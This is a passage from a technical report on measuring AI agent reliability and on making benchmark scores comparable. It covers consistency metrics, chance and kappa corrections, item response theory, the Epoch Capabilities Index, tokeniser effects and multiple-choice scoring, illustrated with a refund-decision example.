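|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

A supplier could thus raise its score by running fewer tests. Results with different numbers of runs are comparable only after a correction, which takes one line:

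corrected score = (*K* × *C*ₒᵤₜ − 1) / (*K* − 1)

With five runs, the correction lowers a reported score of 0.60 to 0.50. The corrected score equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs of runs that end differently. It can fall below zero for a single task, but over many tasks it averages out to the true value.

Rabanser and colleagues used five runs for every model and acknowledge in their definition that the variance estimate is biased. Correcting the bias wouldn't change how their models rank on outcome consistency, but it would lower every score that is below 1 and make the differences between models 25% larger.

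### How the study tested 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and they used only its validation split of 165 questions. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

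Each model attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero where the supplier allowed it, but the reasoning models ran at their default settings, so comparisons between them and the other models also reflect a difference in sampling.

The tests of robustness changed one thing at a time and compared accuracy before and after:

*R* = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

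Chance can lower the score but cannot raise it above the cap of 1, which is one of several weaknesses of ratios to a baseline.

For the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways to imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The automatic clean-up removed formatting leftovers and very short versions. This is a weaker filter than the Maryland study's checks on meaning, so faulty paraphrases may explain part of any drop in accuracy.

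The environment test changed formats but not content. On τ-bench, for instance, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". If the agent used a new parameter name, the harness translated it back before running the tool, so any extra failures came from how the agent handled the new format rather than from a broken tool.

In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a message about too many requests. This sounds severe, but the published pseudocode retries the call up to three times before returning an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that an error reaches the agent is

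0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the experiments followed the pseudocode, an agent that made ten calls would have encountered an error in only about one run in five. A shop testing how its refund agent handles a failing payment service should make sure the errors reach the agent, and check in particular that it doesn't issue a refund twice after a timeout.

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. This works with any system that can answer a question, unlike methods that use log-probabilities or internal activity. To measure safety, they used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules.

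### What the study found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the limited set of tools in τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier, while agents on the open web can go wrong in more ways.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. Costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. The version of the study presented at ICML 2026 corrects a mistake that readers found in the outcome-consistency calculation, so figures from the earlier preprint should not be used.

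The agents were much more alike in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of weak planning, which may be true, but the two scores aren't on the same scale. Runs with the same order must also have the same mix of actions, but the reverse isn't true, as the refund example shows. To measure how much of the gap reflects planning, a tester could shuffle the actions within each run and see how far the score for order falls.

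Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Smaller models may also score as consistent because they fail the hard tasks every time. The study gives some support for this, because several models were more consistent on the harder GAIA tasks, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to low accuracy. Separate figures for tasks that a model always solves and tasks that it never solves would help to distinguish these explanations.

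Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed formats, but the fault test was mild, which makes that result less reassuring. Models were less robust to reworded instructions. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search.

Newer models, especially Claude models, estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they had not become better at identifying which tasks they had failed. A shop that sends low-confidence refunds to a human needs the second ability more. Newer models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

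### How far the results reach

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose the measures themselves. Setting the temperature to zero may also overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to be accurate.

The most important limitation for comparing systems is that the Princeton researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, and they say that others could give quite different reliability profiles. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes experiments that injected faults into an agent's web traffic, in which reliability depended on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. The scores in the Princeton study therefore describe pairs of a model and a scaffold, and anyone who puts one of these models into their own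 scaffold has to measure consistency again.

The small number of airline tasks is another reason for caution. Five runs on each of 26 tasks give 130 results, but a tester learns less about other tasks from these than from single runs on 130 different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. When they treated the 400 results as separate tasks, the standard error of the success rate was 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.3.

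Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures because current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent.

### Consistency from one task to another

Repeated runs of one task can't show whether an agent approaches different tasks in a similar way. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, propose a score for this, the Behavioral Consistency Metric. They applied it to 9,191 trajectories from six systems that repaired faults in software, as follows:

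1. They described each trajectory by twelve features, such as the number of messages, their average length, the share of steps that edit a file and the share that produce an error.
2. They trained a program on the trajectories of all six systems to predict from these features whether the agent had succeeded.
3. For each trajectory, they used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted chance of success. The result is an attribution vector, a list of twelve numbers.
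4. They compared the vectors in pairs and averaged the similarity.

For *k* trajectories with attribution vectors φ, the metric is

BCM = 2/(*k*(*k* − 1)) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ) / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖)

Each term is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Banerjee and Raichura calculated the metric over all of a system's trajectories, and again for repeated attempts at the same task:

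| System | Success rate | Score across tasks | Score within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.814 | 0.897 (four tasks only) |
| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 |

GPT-4o and the largest Llama system had almost the same success rate, but their scores for consistency across tasks differed by a factor of eleven. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that consistency is distinct from success. They also conclude that consistency across tasks is distinct from consistency within a task, because the Llama systems behaved fairly similarly when they repeated a task but not when they moved to another.

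Banerjee and Raichura say that the metric's features can be computed for all systems "regardless of architecture". This is true of the neural network's architecture, since anyone with the action logs can count messages and edits, but the counts also depend on the scaffold, which determines what a message contains and which commands the agent uses to search or edit. A system that puts three commands in one message will seem to take fewer steps than one that sends them separately. All three Llama systems used a scaffold called SWE-agent, and Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that this confounds the gap between open and closed models with the scaffold.

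When Banerjee and Raichura compared the twelve features directly, on a common scale, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the open models no longer ranked below the closed ones. They interpret this as evidence that the attribution vectors capture a signal that the raw features miss. However, the prediction program might also have created the gap. Suppose one system writes unusually long messages and often succeeds. The program may learn that long messages predict success, and then give every trajectory from that system a large positive value for message length. The vectors would look alike even if the system had approached each task differently.

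Banerjee and Raichura mention this possibility but did not run the checks that could rule it out, such as shuffling the success labels or controlling for each system separately. They also didn't test other prediction programs or temperatures. The program was only moderately accurate, with a 69% chance of ranking a successful trajectory above a failed one. Because the comparison within tasks uses the same attribution vectors, holding the task constant doesn't remove the problem.

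For now, the scores are too uncertain for an auditor to rank systems from different suppliers. A better test would run all the models in the same scaffold and check whether the ranking stays the same when the prediction program changes. Even then, a high score would not always be good, since a refund agent, for example, should handle a routine return and a suspected fraud differently.

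## Normalising scores so that they can be compared

Guessing can get half the answers right on one test and a tenth on another, so a score of 60% can be poor on the first test but respectable on the second. Normalising a score means rescaling it against a stated reference, such as the result of guessing, the system's own score before a change, or another system's score. Each kind of rescaling removes one difference between tests or systems, and each can mislead differently.

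### Correcting for guessing

The simplest correction sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correction for chance, a system that answers 40% of questions correctly scores 0.20 if each question has four options and 0.33 if each has ten. If a benchmark mixes the two formats, the tester should correct the score for each format before averaging them.

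Chance is usually set at 1 divided by the number of options, as one leaderboard in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) does for four of its six benchmarks. This figure is too low when some answers are correct more often than others. If the refund policy requires a denial for 70 of 100 test requests, a system that denies everything scores 70%. With two options and chance set at 50%, its corrected score is 0.40, even though it ignores the content of the requests. The tester should instead set chance at 70%, the highest score a system can get without using the input.

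Models may also do better when the right answer has a particular letter. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B that got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right on one task. One version was ahead on questions whose correct answer was A, and the other on questions whose correct answer was C. A test in which A was the correct answer too often would favour one of them, and the correction for guessing would not remove the advantage.

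The correction doesn't make two systems easier to tell apart either. With four options, it divides every score by 0.75, which increases both the gap between the systems and the margin of error by a third.

Some benchmarks also need their maximum score corrected because their answer keys contain mistakes. According to *Included benchmarks*, a page from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, originally had errors. Epoch AI therefore rescales the scores so that the highest possible score counts as 1. If that maximum is 57%, a raw score of 40% becomes 0.70. This is fair only if no system earns points on the faulty problems. A system that happened to give the same wrong answers as the key could score above 1.

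### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Agreement between two wordings needs a similar correction, because an accurate system will usually agree with itself even if its errors are random. If two independent sets of answers each have accuracy *a*, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

At 95% accuracy this comes to 90.5%, and at 50% accuracy it is 50%. Cohen's kappa, which the tests of judge models used to compare annotators, applies the correction for guessing to agreement, with this figure as chance. The correction can reverse the order of two systems, as in this example with 1,000 refund requests in two wordings:

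| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each wording | 95% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 93% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Requests with different decisions | 70 | 250 |
| Requests wrong in both wordings | 15 | 375 |

An auditor who wants to know how customers fare should look at raw agreement together with accuracy. Wording changes the decision for 7% of System A's customers and 25% of System B's, and System A is also right far more often. Kappa instead measures how closely errors are tied to particular requests, which is useful to an engineer looking for a faulty rule. When System B gets a request wrong in one wording, there is a 75% chance that it also gets it wrong in the other, compared with 30% for System A.

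Kappa would make a poor pass mark, though, because a supplier can score higher by leaving errors uncorrected. Suppose the supplier of System B fixes all 375 requests that the system got wrong in both wordings and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87.5% and agreement stays at 75%, but kappa falls from 0.50 to −0.14.

Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. If a system makes one error in 100 requests under each of two wordings, kappa is 1 if both errors fall on the same request and −0.01 if they fall on different ones. With no errors, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

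### Ratios to a baseline

Robustness tests often divide accuracy after a change by accuracy before it. The resulting ratio doesn't show the system's starting accuracy, which can matter a great deal. A fall from 90% to 81% gives a ratio of 0.9, and so does a fall from 30% to 27%. In 1,000 decisions, the first fall means 90 fewer correct ones and the second means 30 fewer. The first system's error rate almost doubles, from 10% to 19%, while the second's rises only from 70% to 73%.

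If guessing can earn points, the tester should correct for it before dividing the scores. On questions with four options, the ratio of corrected scores is 0.86 for the first system and 0.40 for the second, which has lost most of its small advantage over guessing.

A ratio of 1 can also hide changed decisions, since a rewording may turn as many right decisions wrong as wrong ones right.

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) audited ten open models for social bias. Each test item had one continuation that matched a stereotype and one that went against it, and Kumar measured which one each model assigned a higher probability. A score of 0.5 meant no preference. The score used log-probabilities per token, so it was also affected by how tokenisers split each language. The average was 0.536 in English and 0.528 in Spanish, but the models preferred the same continuation in both languages on only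 63% of items. Agreement with the original English was 54% for Swahili and 70% for reworded English. Kumar argues that the averages can't distinguish less bias from a different pattern of bias, so the lower Spanish average may not mean that the models were less biased in Spanish.

### How a cap turns noise into fragility

Some robustness scores, including those in the Princeton study of agents, cap the ratio at 1. This lowers any ratio that chance pushes above 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the average is below 1 even when the change has no effect.

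This affects weaker systems more. If a system has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, both before and after a harmless change, its capped ratio averages about 0.97. For a system with a 30% chance, the average is about 0.92, so the weaker system seems more fragile even though the change affected neither. Averaging the results of several robustness tests doesn't help, because the cap biases each of them downward.

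Ignoring the sign of a difference causes the same problem. Kumar calculates that with 360 items, the absolute gap between two averages would be about 0.008 even if nothing had changed, and so also reports the signed change. Similarly, a tester can report the uncapped ratio or the difference in percentage points, with a confidence interval. If the interval includes the value for no change, the test has not found fragility.

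### Putting different tests on one scale

None of these corrections lets an auditor compare systems that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. The same model took both tests, so the gap comes from the difficulty of the problems.

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and item response theory began as a way to solve it. The method estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item, or question, from a table of who got what right. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, use its three common versions. In the simplest, the probability that a system with ability θ answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly is

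*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, it has a 73% chance. The second version adds a discrimination, *a*, which determines how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

With *a* = 2, the system that is one unit above the item has an 88% chance, and one that is one unit below has a 12% chance. The third version adds a guessing rate, *c*:

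*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

This builds the correction for guessing into the scale, item by item. For items with four options, *c* might be 0.25, so even a system with very low ability would be expected to get about a quarter of them right.

The different tests still need some overlap. If one group of systems took only the easy test and another took only the hard one, the data would not show whether the second group scored lower because it was less able or because its test was harder.

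### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the second version to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

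where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which has the same role as discrimination.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Two fixed points set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

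Epoch AI illustrates the formula with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which contains unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, which contains visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for capability gives

*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The first model's capability is 145.4 + 0.364/0.08, or about 150. The second's is 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, also about 150. The two models are equally capable on this scale, and the 13-point gap in their raw scores comes from the steeper slope of ARC-AGI. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single figure.

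An ECI value is meaningful only when compared with another. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares ECI values to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. In the median paper, the model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, which is 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9).

### What the index leaves out

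The ECI compresses each model's abilities into one number. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that this number and the benchmark's parameters explained 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Gemini models doing the reverse. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Tests of refund decisions are therefore more useful than the index to a shop choosing a refund system.

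The index also uses each benchmark's average score, not the results on individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone arbitrarily split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect give it double weight, although no model had answered any new questions. A developer whose model did well on that benchmark would benefit from the split.

Averages also hide how a benchmark combines its results. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected detailed results from 30 agent benchmarks and rescored them under different rules. Requiring an agent to pass every check on a task could bring its success rate close to zero even when it passed many of them. One of the benchmarks, on legal work, has about 60 checks per task. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 60 less than 5% of the time. The ECI would treat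 such a benchmark as very difficult. Krsteski and colleagues also calculated their own capability scores from the detailed results, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI ranking. The two rankings therefore broadly agree, but many pairs of models could still be ordered differently.

If someone has tested a model at several levels of thinking effort or through several providers, Epoch AI uses its highest score on each benchmark. This suits a measure of what a model can do at its best, but a business that runs the model on a cheaper setting may get worse results. Taking the highest score also favours models with more test results. If a model's true score is 60% on each of four settings, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the four will average about 62%. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by treating each level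 of thinking effort as a separate test taker.

Developers also report some of the scores themselves, and may choose flattering ones or train their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate the gap between open and closed models.

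### When a question is harder for one system than another

Item response theory gives each item one difficulty for all test takers. This requires measurement invariance, which means that two systems with the same ability have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever group they belong to:

*P*(correct | θ, group) = *P*(correct | θ)

An item shows differential item functioning when models of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. For example, a very long complaint with the order number at the top may be harder for a state-space model than for a transformer that applies the refund policy equally well. Including more such requests would lower the state-space model's score for a reason unrelated to the policy.

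*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that evaluators cannot assume measurement invariance between language models. Developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data. Training a model on legal questions, for example, may raise its score on a broad test without improving its general ability.

Dhar and colleagues tested invariance across languages. They gave 102 models a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a set of exam questions in seven. The test takers were the same in every language, so the study asked whether a translated question still worked like the original. They proceeded as follows:

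1. They estimated the difficulty of every item separately in each language.
2. They chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors.
3. They used the anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, since a language may be harder overall.
4. They checked whether the difficulty of each remaining item still differed significantly from its difficulty in English.

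On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the exam items that Dhar and colleagues tested failed the check. Swahili had the highest failure rate on the exam items, at 69%. Among the items that failed, the shift was large enough to change a model's chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points. Dhar and colleagues traced the problem to individual items instead of whole languages, so better translations could fix much of it.

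Item difficulty also carried over between languages much better than discrimination did. Difficulty rankings had an average correlation of about 0.5 between languages, compared with about 0.1 for discrimination rankings. A more detailed scale can therefore transfer less well. However, all the models had fewer than 20 billion weights, and both tests were translated from English, so these figures may not apply to larger models or to questions originally written in other languages.

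### Differences between model families

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (May 2025) described the search for differential item functioning between model families as still at an early stage. Two studies from 2026 have since looked for it.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five benchmarks, each with results from at least 1,823 models. They estimated several abilities for every model without using its family name, measured how much each item still favoured some families over others, and kept the half of the items with the smallest differences. To avoid circular reasoning, they chose the items using models from one group of publishers and scored models from another.

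Overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But when two models had been within one percentage point of each other, swaps were common. Choosing a random half of the items with a similar mix of topics and difficulty also produces some swaps, so Zheng and Yang used this as a comparison:

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Swapped on the items with the smallest family differences | Swapped on random items |
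|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, a lead of less than one point therefore depended heavily on which items the benchmark included. No family benefited consistently. Some of the extra swaps, about 10 points' worth on those four benchmarks, occurred between models of the same family, so family differences account for only part of the effect. All five families consist of transformers, some of them mixture-of-experts models, so the study can't show whether items work the same way for state-space or diffusion models, where larger differences would be less surprising.

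Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench, a set of about 400 prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, and compared the two groups within each band. The groups still passed a handful of items at different rates, but most of these differences disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models on their results for the same kind of prompt, such as requests for copyrighted text.

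The likely explanation is that HarmBench measures several tendencies and adds them up. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results better than any model with a single ability. Two refund systems could produce the same pattern if one is better with dates and the other with identity checks. If their total scores were equal, every date request would seem biased towards the first system, even though the requests may be fair. Scoring dates and identity separately would remove the apparent bias. However, Stewart and colleagues had too few models from each developer to rule out real differences in how the two companies' models respond to particular subjects.

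Both methods need results from many systems. An auditor with only two refund systems can't tell whether an item is unfairly hard for one of them, because a single wrong answer could just as well come from lower ability. The auditor can still report separate scores for each part of the policy and inspect the requests on which the systems differ. The systems may differ on many requests even if their total scores are close. Krsteski and colleagues cite research in which language models with identical accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of items. The auditor can then send the same requests in another format, for instance with the order number at the end of the complaint, and check whether the gap between the systems remains.

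### Scores relative to a reference system

An auditor can also make results comparable by running a reference system on the same test and dividing the supplier's score by the reference score. If the reference wrongly approves 4% of requests and a supplier's system wrongly approves 3%, the ratio is 0.75. On a harder set of requests, the rates might be 8% and 6%, which gives the same ratio. The auditor needs no model of ability or difficulty and has to test only two systems.

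AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chat systems from MLCommons, an industry consortium. In version 1.0, from December 2024, most grades depended on how a system's rate of unsafe replies compared with that of reference models. An auditor who quotes such a grade should give the version, because a new reference or threshold can change a system's grade even if the system has not changed.

The ratio also becomes unreliable when errors are rare. If the reference makes five errors in 1,000 requests and the supplier's system makes ten, the ratio is 2, but two systems with the same true error rate would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Using a reference also does not remove differential item functioning. A system built on the same model as the reference will probably tend to make errors on the same requests, while a system with another architecture may make errors on requests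 that the reference handles easily.

A normalised score also depends on the choice of reference. If the reference wrongly approves 20% of requests, a system with half as many errors still wrongly approves 10%. If the shop's contract allows wrong approvals on at most 1% of requests, the auditor has to compare the system's own error rate with that limit.

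## Scoring models that process and produce text differently

Rescaling a score can't correct a scoring method that favours one kind of model. A harness may measure in tokens, which differ between models, or search for the answer in a place where one of the models never writes it. Either mistake can determine which refund system scores higher, regardless of the decisions the systems make.

### Loss per token and bits per byte

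Developers often compare language models by how well they predict a text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Average loss per token is not comparable between models with different tokenisers, because a model that splits text into fewer, longer tokens has to predict more text with each token.

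Bits per byte divides the total loss by the length of the text itself. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and a letter of plain English takes up one. If a text of *B* bytes becomes *N* tokens with an average loss of ℓ nats, then

bits per byte = (*N* × ℓ) / (*B* × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte complaint:

| | Model A | Model B |
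|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but Model B predicts the complaint better as a whole.

Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokeniser, although many researchers say it is. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models, which give every token in a vocabulary of *V* tokens the same probability, so each token takes log₂ *V* bits. A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, an untrained model scored 3.24 bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and 3.93 with one of about a million. The vocabulary size that gave an untrained model the lowest bits per byte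 was 504 tokens in Hindi and about 117,000 in Russian.

The untrained models differ because a typical tokeniser has already learned which strings are common and turns them into single tokens. Even a model that picks tokens at random therefore produces ordinary text more often than one that picks bytes at random.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can meet three desirable conditions at once. Only the true probabilities should get the best score, two models that give every text the same probability should score the same, and all untrained models should tie. Untrained models with different tokenisers make different predictions, so they cannot always tie under a metric that depends only on predictions and gives the best score only to the true probabilities.

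An auditor comparing complete systems can accept the head start, since the tokeniser is part of each system. A researcher who wants to measure only the network's contribution could subtract the score of an untrained model with the same tokeniser.

Tokenisers also change what models can do. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with the same training budget and the same design apart from the tokeniser. The best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average across five languages, and by 46 points on one benchmark. Some of this gap may come from model size, because a larger vocabulary adds weights. A scoring method should leave such differences in the results, since they are differences in behaviour.

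### Better prediction can go with a worse decision

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts the exact text of an answer, but a refund customer only cares which answer it chooses. When the answer must be one of a fixed set of options, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of the correct one into two parts:

−log₂ *p*(correct) = −log₂ Σ *p*(option) − log₂ [*p*(correct) / Σ *p*(option)]

The sum runs over all the options. The first part, the format term, is the cost of giving one of the listed answers at all. The second, the decision term, is the cost of choosing the correct one among them. Suppose the correct decision is "approve":

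| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "approve" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "deny" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probability of any other text | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Format term | 1.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Decision term | 0.42 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Total for "approve" | 1.74 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Preferred option | Approve | Deny |

Model D predicts the correct answer better than Model C but still makes the wrong decision. It scores well on the total because it rarely produces anything other than the two permitted words.

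Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the format and decision terms for 49 trained models on four benchmarks, with the options scored in two ways. In every case, the format term accounted for more of the difference between tokenisers. They also examined a set of models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenisers. Among these models, the strongest correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores was −0.30, on school mathematics problems, and the correlation on a grammar test was +0.02. If fewer bits meant better answers, the correlations would be strongly negative. Noise in the scores weakened them, but not enough to explain why they were so weak.

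These models had only about a billion weights. Earlier research cited by Schaeffer and Koyejo did find that released models that predicted text better also tended to score higher on benchmarks, but those models also differed in size and training data. Bits per byte may therefore separate a strong model from a weak one but be a poor way to compare two similar ones.

### Scoring multiple-choice options

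A similar problem arises when harnesses score multiple-choice tests by probability. An option's total log-probability falls with every extra token, which favours short options. The widely used lm-evaluation-harness therefore reports two kinds of accuracy. One takes the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's answer, and the other takes the option with the highest log-probability per character. Dividing by characters is safer than dividing by tokens, which would make the score depend on the tokeniser.

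Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, also consider a third rule, based on pointwise mutual information (PMI). It subtracts the log-probability that the option would have without the question, so that a phrase gains nothing from being common. The three rules can disagree about the same model:

| Option | Characters | Log-probability | Per character | Log-probability without the question | PMI score |
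|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deny it" | 7 | −6 | −0.86 | −8 | 2 |
| "Refund the customer in full" | 27 | −9 | −0.33 | −10 | 1 |

The model chooses to deny the request under the total and PMI rules, and to grant it under the per-character rule.

Schaeffer and Koyejo point out two further flaws in how the harness calculates these probabilities. It adds no end marker to an option, so the probability of "Refund" includes replies that go on to say "Refund refused". It also relies on the prompt splitting into the same tokens with or without an option after it. For two of the 14 tokenisers in one set, the split sometimes changed, and the harness then fed the model a token sequence that its tokeniser would never produce. The harness could also leave part of an option out of the calculation or include part of the prompt.

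A tester can avoid differences in answer length by listing the options with letters and scoring only the letters. But a model then has to connect each letter with its option, and small models often can't. All 49 models in Schaeffer and Koyejo's comparison performed at chance when scored on letters. Qian and colleagues found that scoring the full text of the answers, without listing the options, gave more informative results for models with two billion weights, while scoring letters became more competitive for larger models.

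The choice of set-up can change how models rank. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, which differed only in their training data, under two plausible set-ups. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6, which, with no ties, means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models reversed order. The model that came first under one set-up came last under the other. The set-ups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the scores, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to question format alone.

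### Option probabilities and written answers

A tester can let the model write its answer and then extract the decision from the text, instead of reading off the probabilities of the possible answers. This works with any system that returns text, and it is closer to what customers experience. It also lets a reasoning model work through the problem before it answers. Reading off probabilities takes less compute and always produces a choice, but that choice can be misleading. If a model gives "approve" and "deny" a combined probability of 1%, the harness still records the more probable of the two as its decision.

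*Inference for Reasoning Models* compares the two methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, stayed the same throughout. Some prompts used a chat template, the set of markers that shows a chat model where each speaker's turn begins and ends:

| Prompt | How the harness obtained the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
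| Chat template, no solved examples | From the written reply | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five solved examples | From the written reply | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five solved examples | From the option probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat template | From the letter probabilities at the start of the reply | 21.1% |

The scores span 56 percentage points, but the first three are within 2 points of each other. The 21.1% score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. It is little evidence of what the model knows, because the harness looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, where the template did not reliably place it.

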